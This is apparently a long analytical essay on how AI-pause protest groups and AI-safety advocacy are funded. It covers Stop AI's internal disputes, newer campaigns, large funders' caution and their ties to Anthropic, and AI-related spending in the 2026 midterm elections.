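In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Stop AI said that Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to give him the funds. It said that he had also renounced nonviolence, and that the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. The group kept him away from the money, warned the police and expelled him. On 21 November OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its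 offices. He disappeared and was still missing in April 2026, so the only public account of the confrontation is from the other members.

Members had already been fighting over money and control of the group's social media accounts, according to a summary of SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. Kirchner's disappearance also undid the subpoena. The hearing about it could not go ahead without him, so the group lost its chance to question Altman. Hall called this a "heavy blow". The group had spent a year getting arrested, partly to have its argument heard in court.

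If Stop AI's statement is accurate, the dispute did not directly cost it any money. It has not said how much the fund held or whether donations fell afterwards. Damage to its reputation may have hurt its finances more, since a new donor would now have to ask who controls the bank account.

Hall's refusal protected the money, but it left him to face an angry co-founder alone. A bank account that requires two people to approve each payment costs little and would have given him some protection. A fiscal sponsor, like the one PauseAI US used in 2024, would have protected him more, because the sponsor would have held the money and nobody in the group could have handed it over on the spot. But few sponsors would want to take responsibility for a group that plans to break the law.

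Stop AI says it also removed Reichstadter in 2025. By April 2026 it had five co-leaders, so the group depends less on any one person, although it is unclear how the co-leaders share control of the money. One of them, Valerie Sizemore, told Goldman that the group was still focused on protests at AI companies' headquarters. By the time Kaufmyn was sentenced, it was turning towards City Hall. Blockades could so become a smaller part of its work, which would make the group easier to fund.

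### Why institutions avoid civil disobedience

A foundation that funds a group like Stop AI takes on risks that it would not face with a research institute. A grant specifically for a blockade would fund a crime. Even a general grant could draw the foundation into a lawsuit. OpenAI used a subpoena to ask about Encode's funders, even though Encode had not blockaded anyone.

Funders also have to worry about what a supporter might do alone. The man accused of attacking Altman's home in April 2026 had joined Stop AI's public forum months earlier and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it told him yes, and he stopped posting. The moderators seem to have handled this well, but the group still had to explain itself to reporters.

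Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of these groups, told Goldman that warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, said it would be wrong to blame such violence on the groups' mere existence, and that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. Two incidents are too few to show whether Stop AI made violence more or less likely. A cautious foundation could still decline to fund it, because the foundation's name would appear in the news either way.

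The damage can also spread to other grantees. A foundation that already supports a lobbying group may fear that politicians would refuse to meet the group's lobbyists if the foundation also paid for blockades. After Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* appeared in 2025, someone replying on behalf of PauseAI objected to the label "anti-AI" and asked for a different title.

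Funding is still possible. The Climate Emergency Fund has supported climate groups known for disruptive protests by paying for legal activities such as recruitment and training. An AI funder could do the same, or pay for training in nonviolence, which Stop AI needed. The funder would still have to accept that paying for training frees the group's other money for blockades.

Some small groups would struggle to get grants even if they never broke a law. The Social Change Nest's *What do grassroots groups need to thrive?*, which covers grassroots groups in general, says that most lack the structures funders look for, and that applying for grants and reporting on them takes a lot of their time. A group that meets in a bar doesn't need most of the bookkeeping, software and insurance that PauseAI US pays for, at least until it wants to hire someone, rent a hall that requires insurance, or take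 a foundation's money.

### Three newer groups

Several later campaigns have avoided civil disobedience, and some planned to raise funds from the start. The table compares them with Stop AI and PauseAI UK. Of the five, only PauseAI UK seems to have published its yearly costs.

| Group | Who does the work | Sources of money | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | Five co-leaders and volunteers | Unnamed | Not public |
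| Humans in Control | Paid staff who train volunteers | Small and large donors | Not public |
| Pull the Plug | Team of five and volunteers | Members, foundations, individuals | Not public |
| Firebell | Members (planned) | None announced | Not public |
| PauseAI UK | Small staff and about 20 regular volunteers | Members and individuals | About £100,000 |

Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026. In the long term, the group wants an international agreement that would stop anyone from developing superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people could control it. Before that, it wants to make AI an issue in the 2028 American presidential election. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit their own teams, with a focus on states that vote early in the primaries. In August, Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as director.

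The group has both legal forms. Its 501(c)(3) pays for public education and training, and its 501(c)(4) pays for work with candidates that a charity may not fund. Humans in Control told readers that gifts to the 501(c)(4) were especially useful. It asks for small monthly gifts to broaden its support and for large commitments over several years to pay its staff. Its plan explains why. If it had three employees on the same salaries as PauseAI US, the two years to the election would cost:

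- Salaries: 2 × $260,000 = $520,000
- Needed each month: $520,000 ÷ 24 = about $21,700
- Donors needed at $20 a month: about 1,080

Humans in Control accepts money from employees of the leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. This still allows donations from early employees, who may own a great deal of stock. Read literally, the rule would exclude Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, now Meta, but it is presumably meant for people who still run AI companies.

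Pull the Plug, which co-organised the London march of February 2026, wants the British government to set up citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. It does not ask for a pause. Pull the Plug's *About Us* lists a team of five, one of whom raises money through memberships, foundations and individual gifts. PauseAI Global still had no full-time fundraiser after three years. It isn't clear how many of Pull the Plug's team are paid. Five full-time jobs at the British minimum wage would cost around £125,000 a year, more than PauseAI UK's whole budget.

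According to Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI*, the group planned another national march for 5 December 2026 and let supporters pay what they could for a bus seat. Pay-what-you-can fares help poorer people come, but someone has to cover the shortfall. If a coach cost £1,000 and 40 passengers paid £10 each, the group would lose £600 per coach, so a bigger march could leave it with less money.

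Firebell would cost much less. Katja Grace's *Memo* (2026) proposed it in November as a membership group for people who endorse a statement that AI is an emergency. Members would spread the word, talk in a private forum and perhaps ring bells across a city at 8 p.m. The group would need a website and a forum moderator. Grace was still asking readers whether they would join.

### Does a lack of money make groups timid?

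Gates no longer led Humans in Control when the round-up of grassroots groups came out on 25 November. The groups wrote most of the entries themselves, and nobody had independently verified their claims. The round-up is useful to donors as a directory, but the groups' descriptions of their own needs or success are weak evidence.

Gates argues that the chance to slow down AI probably won't last long. Moving money to a group takes time, and the group needs more time to turn it into results, so a donor who waits months may be too late. Meanwhile, groups used to having no money develop a "scarcity mindset" and miss chances to achieve something ambitious. Gates also thinks many people wrongly assume that someone else is already funding this work.

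The history of these groups only partly supports Gates's claim about caution. Stop AI took the boldest action of any of them with no known institutional money. CAIP took on too much, hiring ten people without the reserves to keep them. PauseAI Global missed part of an opportunity when public interest rose in September 2026, but its chief executive said this was because it lacked capacity. A shortage of money seems to stop groups from hiring and planning ahead more than it stops them from protesting. Groups that gave up before anyone heard of them could fit Gates's claim better, but they leave little evidence.

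Gates's claim that the field gets little money is much easier to support than the claim that it is "arguably" the most underfunded part of AI safety given its potential, because nobody knows what these groups would achieve with more money. Humans in Control said it was too early to tell whether its volunteers would stay and build teams that could work without close supervision.

Groups differ in how soon they need money. PauseAI Global expected its money to last until about December, so a delay of a few weeks could decide whether it kept its staff. Pull the Plug's march was ten days after the round-up, too soon for most new gifts to help. Humans in Control has until the primaries of early 2028, but organisers who start late will have fewer trained volunteers by then. A promise of two years' funding would help it more than the same amount spent by Christmas.

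Only some donors, such as individuals and SFF's speculators, can act within weeks. Their money suits a group that already has a bank account and someone trusted to run it, so a volunteer campaign that wants emergency money has to do some of this administrative work before the emergency.

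## Why large funders held back and what changed in 2026

Gates's complaint about grassroots groups is part of a wider complaint that donors to AI safety pay for research and neglect politics. The wider complaint became harder to argue in 2026, when groups that favour AI rules raised tens of millions of dollars around the American midterm elections. Very little of this money seems to have reached the groups that want a pause.

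### How much goes to advocacy?

Tristan Williams's figure of about $20 million a year for direct advocacy comes from multiplying two guesses, the field's total income and the share of it that pays for advocacy. Both have wide ranges:

- Best guess: $800 million × 2.5% = $20 million
- Lowest: $400 million × 1% = $4 million
- Highest: $2 billion × 15% = $300 million

The highest result is 75 times the lowest. Williams looked through public grant lists without doing a full count, and some funders warn that their lists may omit political grants. The estimate also covers only direct advocacy, meaning mostly lobbying by 501(c)(4)s, so a grant to PauseAI for protests would not count towards the 2.5%.

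Even grants that appear on public lists can be hard to find. The essay that urged individuals to fund 501(c)(4)s found only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient Giving made in 2025. A reader named five more, each above $1 million, and the essay's author admitted that searching for the word "policy" had not been a robust method. The five extra recipients were apparently all charities, so the correction has little bearing on lobbying. The gap in lobbying spending is much clearer. According to the same essay, the AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $310,000.

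Nobody seems to have published direct advocacy's share of funding for 2026. The main funders expected to give about $1.8 billion that year, so if direct advocacy still received $20 million, its share would have fallen to about 1%. Adding the $80 million raised by Public First Action, a new political group, would bring it to about 5%. But part of that $80 million came from an AI company, and much of the spending by the group and its allies was on elections, which Williams was not trying to measure.

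### The fear of backing the wrong policy

Open Philanthropy explained its caution in its own words before it changed its name. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes a problem it calls "sign uncertainty": a funder may not know whether achieving a policy goal would make the world better or worse. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

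- Expected value: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

A funder who was sure the law was good would value it at 100, five times as much as a funder who was unsure. The chance that the law never passes lowers both figures. For this reason, Open Philanthropy preferred research that could show which goals were worth pursuing, though it also funded some advocacy for goals it had come to favour.

This is a serious argument. A pause that only some countries obeyed might give the lead to less careful developers, and a funder who thinks this likely has a reason to refuse PauseAI however well it is run. But the argument is strongest when there is time to learn more. In 2026 the head of Coefficient Giving's AI work wrote that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years, and that money is worth more to an organisation today than in two years (Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work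 on AI and Biosecurity*). If transformative AI does arrive that soon, the research may come too late to guide a campaign that has not yet started.

A related worry is that advocates will win a bad law that can't be repealed. The United States averages fewer than one full repeal per Congress, according to Williams. Williams replied that a bill can expire automatically or require Congress to renew it, and that critics should say which parts of a bill would do harm. An expiry date would help with a licensing law. It would help less with an international treaty, because countries that rely on each other to stop would want to know that the agreement will last.

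### Partisanship and busy legislators

Williams responded to the fear that advocates will make AI safety a partisan cause by arguing that AI was entering politics anyway, so funders should ask whether careful advocates make polarisation better or worse. Events in 2026 gave both sides some support. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that allies of President Trump had begun attacking Anthropic and safety advocates linked to effective altruism. Yet Public First Action supports candidates from both parties, and the dispute developed around AI companies and election money. Small lobbying groups like CAIP, which had closed a year earlier, are unlikely to have caused much of it.

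Open Philanthropy's own grants may not have helped AI safety's partisan image. Its records show that it gave $552,500 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a Republican-leaning think tank, for policy research and advocacy on AI safety. It later ended this support with a final $423,500, which it calls an "exit grant", and the grant page gives no reason. The decision left AI safety with less support among people who could have made it look less partisan.

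Funders also told Williams that advocates compete for legislators' time. Williams thought a good meeting makes an office more interested in the subject, which helps the next group. That may be right for the few offices that handle AI bills. But Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's director, estimated that an average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. On that estimate, a single half-hour meeting would use up all the time a staffer has for AI that year, and a funder would have good reason to care which group got it.

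ControlAI says that people who warned it about "downside risks" and told it to stick to current issues were wrong. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) cites as evidence that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year and that 112 supported its campaign. This is good evidence that politicians will listen to talk of extinction. It is weaker evidence of how the briefings affected the other lawmakers, who might have become less willing to hear about AI again.

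### Who can judge a lobbyist?

Advocacy is also hard to evaluate, as CAIP's dispute with its funders showed. Green-Lowe blamed the grantmakers' backgrounds. In 2025 he reviewed the careers of staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. He found one person with clear experience of political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one:

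- Advocacy experts: 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5
- Researchers, by a similar method: 15 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 19

That is nearly four researchers for every advocate. The weights are arbitrary, Green-Lowe relied on public career profiles, and he left out SFF's anonymous recommenders. He had also just lost his organisation. Still, different weights would probably not reverse the result, and career researchers plausibly find research proposals easier to judge. Funders ask outsiders for advice, but Green-Lowe thought many of those outsiders were also new to Washington.

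Coefficient Giving has since hired more political expertise. In July 2026 it put Caleb Watney, co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, in charge of its American AI policy work. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he wants philanthropy to provide "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and thoughtful people to debate them. That seems to favour think tanks, and a group that organises marches would probably still find it hard to get a grant.

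Another obstacle is staff time, which Coefficient Giving says is the main limit on how much good it can do. It says it expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. The largest AI grants it names all pay for research or for bringing in researchers: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. It can act fast when it likes a proposal. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, so slow procedure alone would not explain a failure to fund a pause group with a month of money left.

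The shortage of grantmakers affects the whole field. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, says much of the new money may take years to spend because of it. If investigating a $300,000 grant takes even a tenth of the time needed for a $70 million one, a busy grantmaker can give out far more money by choosing the large one, so small campaigns lose out even if nobody objects to their aims.

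### The advocacy that Open Philanthropy did fund

Open Philanthropy did fund some political work. It says its $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was for general support over two years. That is $1.5 million a year, slightly less than the $1.6 million a year CAIP needed. Open Philanthropy also gave $3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that promotes AI issues and does policy research and education.

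It also paid for campaigns in other fields. Kindora, a site that compiles grant data, lists almost $3 million from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund to California YIMBY and almost $2 million to Open New York, both of which campaign for more housing. Its reluctance to fund AI campaigns must therefore have come from doubts about the policies, the groups or the risks of being associated with them.

ARI covers a wide range of AI issues, including current harms, and presents itself as a general source of AI policy advice in Washington. It does not campaign for a pause. Open Philanthropy's four grants, including the two to the Foundation for American Innovation, total about $7 million. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, fifty times as much, to its technical safety, security and field-building work.

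### Do ties to Anthropic bias the grants?

Some critics say the largest funder held back because it is too close to Anthropic to pay people who would restrain it. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US believes this was why Open Philanthropy turned her down. Many of the ties are documented. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had hired him. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, and Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* says that he and Cari Tuna moved a $500 million stake into a non-profit vehicle in 2025.

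Future donors may matter more than past ones. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the fortunes that AI employees give away. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". In its conflict-of-interest policy for staff, Coefficient acknowledges that many team members have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. The policy's definition of a conflict includes those that outsiders merely perceive, but it concerns a person's official duties at Coefficient, so it would not obviously cover a wish to stay on good terms with a whole group of possible donors.

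The critics infer from these ties that Coefficient avoids groups that Anthropic would dislike. One reader of Williams's post thought the bias could arise through hiring, without bad faith, because people tend to employ others who share their worldview. Williams thought some of the people involved trusted AI companies to behave responsibly and so saw less need to lobby against them. Either explanation would produce the same pattern of grants as a deliberate favour to Anthropic.

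Even an honest funder can have a conflict of interest. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* compares AI safety to medicine, where an early investor in a drug company would have to disclose that conflict before funding an institute that evaluates the drug. Its example is SaferAI, which rates AI companies and gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn. The essay acknowledges that SaferAI's three downgrades show some independence, but argues that the funding arrangement is a problem regardless of the ratings.

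Tallinn is also the best counter-example. He led Anthropic's first large investment round and observes its board meetings, yet his money has gone to MIRI and CAIP and, in small amounts, to PauseAI. His stated priorities for SFF include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI. Moskovitz also gave MIRI $10 million. These gifts show that a donor with a stake in Anthropic can still fund people who want to stop it. But two donors are too few to show that such stakes never matter, and Tallinn lets other people make most of the decisions about who gets his money.

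The charge also fits some refusals better than others. Anthropic has paid for campaigns for AI safeguards, so a funder that wanted to please the company could still support moderate regulation. It would have more reason to avoid supporting a pause, which would stop Anthropic from training its next model. Coefficient Giving's grants fit that pattern, but they also fit the sign uncertainty it described openly years ago, meaning doubt about whether a grant would help or harm. A list of the applications it refused, with reasons, might help to show which explanation is right. Without one, the ties are a good reason to ask for more disclosure but only weak evidence that anyone is corrupt.

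### Public First Action and the midterms

In 2026 the big new money went into elections. Much of it passed through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend without limit as long as they don't give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, a network that wants light AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million from investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First launched a few months later to oppose it.

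Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) in this second network, had raised more than $80 million by June 2026, $20 million of it in ten days. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* describes three linked PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. Anthropic had given $20 million, at most a quarter of the total, and the public can't see who gave most of the rest. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First's super PACs another $1 million, and that Anthropic barred the use of its gift on elections. That restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for policy work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

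The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Public First spent about $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Public First's $15 million would have paid for CAIP's whole team for more than nine years, and a supporter of regulation would probably have won the seat without it.

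By October smaller groups had joined in. The table shows sums raised and sums spent, which cannot be added together.

| Organisation | Position | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Stronger safeguards | More than $80 million raised by June |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger safeguards | $11.7 million raised |
| Tomorrow Together | Stronger safeguards | $4 million in spending announced |
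| Leading the Future | Light regulation | $28.4 million spent by mid-October |

The last two figures come from *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), which also found that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the third quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI staff protested. Curi puts total spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million for the election cycle. This fits fairly well with the $79 million Stan reports for AI super PACs on both sides, although the two counts may not cover the same payments.

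It is hard to say what effect the safety side's spending had. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, in an election with many other issues. Leading the Future's biggest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million on a Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. But its opponents can't take all the credit, because AI had become unpopular for reasons such as jobs and data centres. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

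These donors mostly wanted to protect politicians who support regulation. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi he began giving because he feared that a rich and ruthless opponent would frighten politicians into silence. Employees of OpenAI and Redwood Research also gave. None of the groups in the table is known to campaign for a pause. Some candidates went further than the groups. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, for example, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI.

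### A resignation and a promised fortune

Public attention rose sharply in early September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

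Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the resignation post had more than 100 million views within days, and three senators who usually disagreed about AI backed the same bill. Attention grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, 2026).

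PauseAI had spent three years trying to get this kind of coverage, and a single post by an insider got it for free. The post may have worked so well because Coxon had helped build the systems he was warning about, and a campaign can't buy that experience. A campaign group can still turn a week of alarm into members and donors if it has people to answer the emails, but PauseAI Global was already short of staff and had few people to do this.

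Anthropic's employees may also become the field's largest donors. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10% a year:

- $370 billion × 10% = $37 billion a year

Berger rounded this to about $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Most of it would go to other causes. But if 1% went to AI safety, and 2.5% of that to direct advocacy, advocates would get more than $9 million a year.

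The money depends on the listings. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic hoped to list as early as mid-October, at a value approaching $2 trillion, and that OpenAI's plans had slipped towards 2027. Anthropic was still amending its filing on 10 November. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. Pause groups are in the most awkward position, since they would be asking shareholders to fund a campaign that could make their shares worth much less. Some might still agree, since Coxon's colleagues plainly believe that the danger is real, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to protect the value of their shares.

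### How much reached the pause groups?

The new money that the three PauseAI bodies are known to have received in 2026 is tiny by comparison:

- PauseAI Global, one unnamed donation covering two months: $50,000 to $114,000
- PauseAI UK, £13,000 from individuals: about $17,000
- PauseAI US, from FLI: $200,000, which may have arrived in 2025
- Total: $267,000 to $331,000

That is less than 1% of the $48 million that safety donors spent on the elections, and all of it seems to date from before Coxon's resignation. The groups may have received more without disclosing it, and SFF's 2026 round may have added to the total. Another possible source is Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026 with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. It uses SFF's method but plans four rounds a year, which could save small groups the long wait for SFF. Its first results are due on 23 October.

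MIRI is the main exception. Early in 2026 it received $12.9 million from Moskovitz and an anonymous donor, about 40 times the PauseAI total. So large donors did fund advocacy for a halt, but they gave to an established institute that writes books and drafts treaties. ControlAI and Humans in Control have not published their income, and either could have raised more money because of the autumn's publicity.

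Tax law explains part of the gap. As charities, MIRI and PauseAI US could not have done the election work that most of these donors were funding. Timing also mattered, because an election has a fixed date and a visible opponent, and a donor can see within months whether a candidate won. A movement that asks for $1 million to prepare for a future crisis cannot offer anything as definite.

### The critics' map of the money

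Opponents of these groups say a few billionaires have manufactured the fear of AI. David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, made this argument in November 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt. She has mapped hundreds of organisations that favour strict rules or a moratorium, and traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. She says these donors have put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI.

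A later map, in a report by the American campaign group Bull Moose Project, has much larger numbers. According to a *New York Post* column reposted by Bubbles, the report found that a network centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. It also counted $611 million in political donations, and 99.8% of the candidates who received them were Democrats.

Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion is plausible, but the Bull Moose Project's $5.9 billion is too high if it is meant to cover only AI safety spending. Longterm Wiki puts Moskovitz and Tuna's AI safety giving at about $336 million. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025 and 2026 raise that to roughly $1.7 billion, and the field's other main funders gave or expected to give about $1 billion more in those two years. The total is less than half of $5.9 billion, so the Bull Moose Project must have included other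 causes, other donors or much older gifts. Coefficient and its predecessors have given away about $7 billion, most of it for work such as global health. The $611 million is likewise almost 13 times what safety donors spent on the 2026 races.

The critics are right that the money is concentrated. Buterin's gift supplied most of FLI's money, FLI supplied most of PauseAI Global's, and Tallinn backs several funds. But the sums that reached protest groups are far too small to have created a national mood. The roughly $830,000 that PauseAI Global had received by December 2025 is less than a tenth of 1% of Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure. Its volunteers had also been protesting for more than two years before FLI paid for most of its staff.

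Opponents of strict AI laws have rich donors too. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI developers and a few executives and investors to super PACs and other political groups before the midterms. The total includes Anthropic's money, so the report counts the funding that made Public First a force for regulation as industry influence. Voters didn't need either side to persuade them to oppose data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the night of the midterms.
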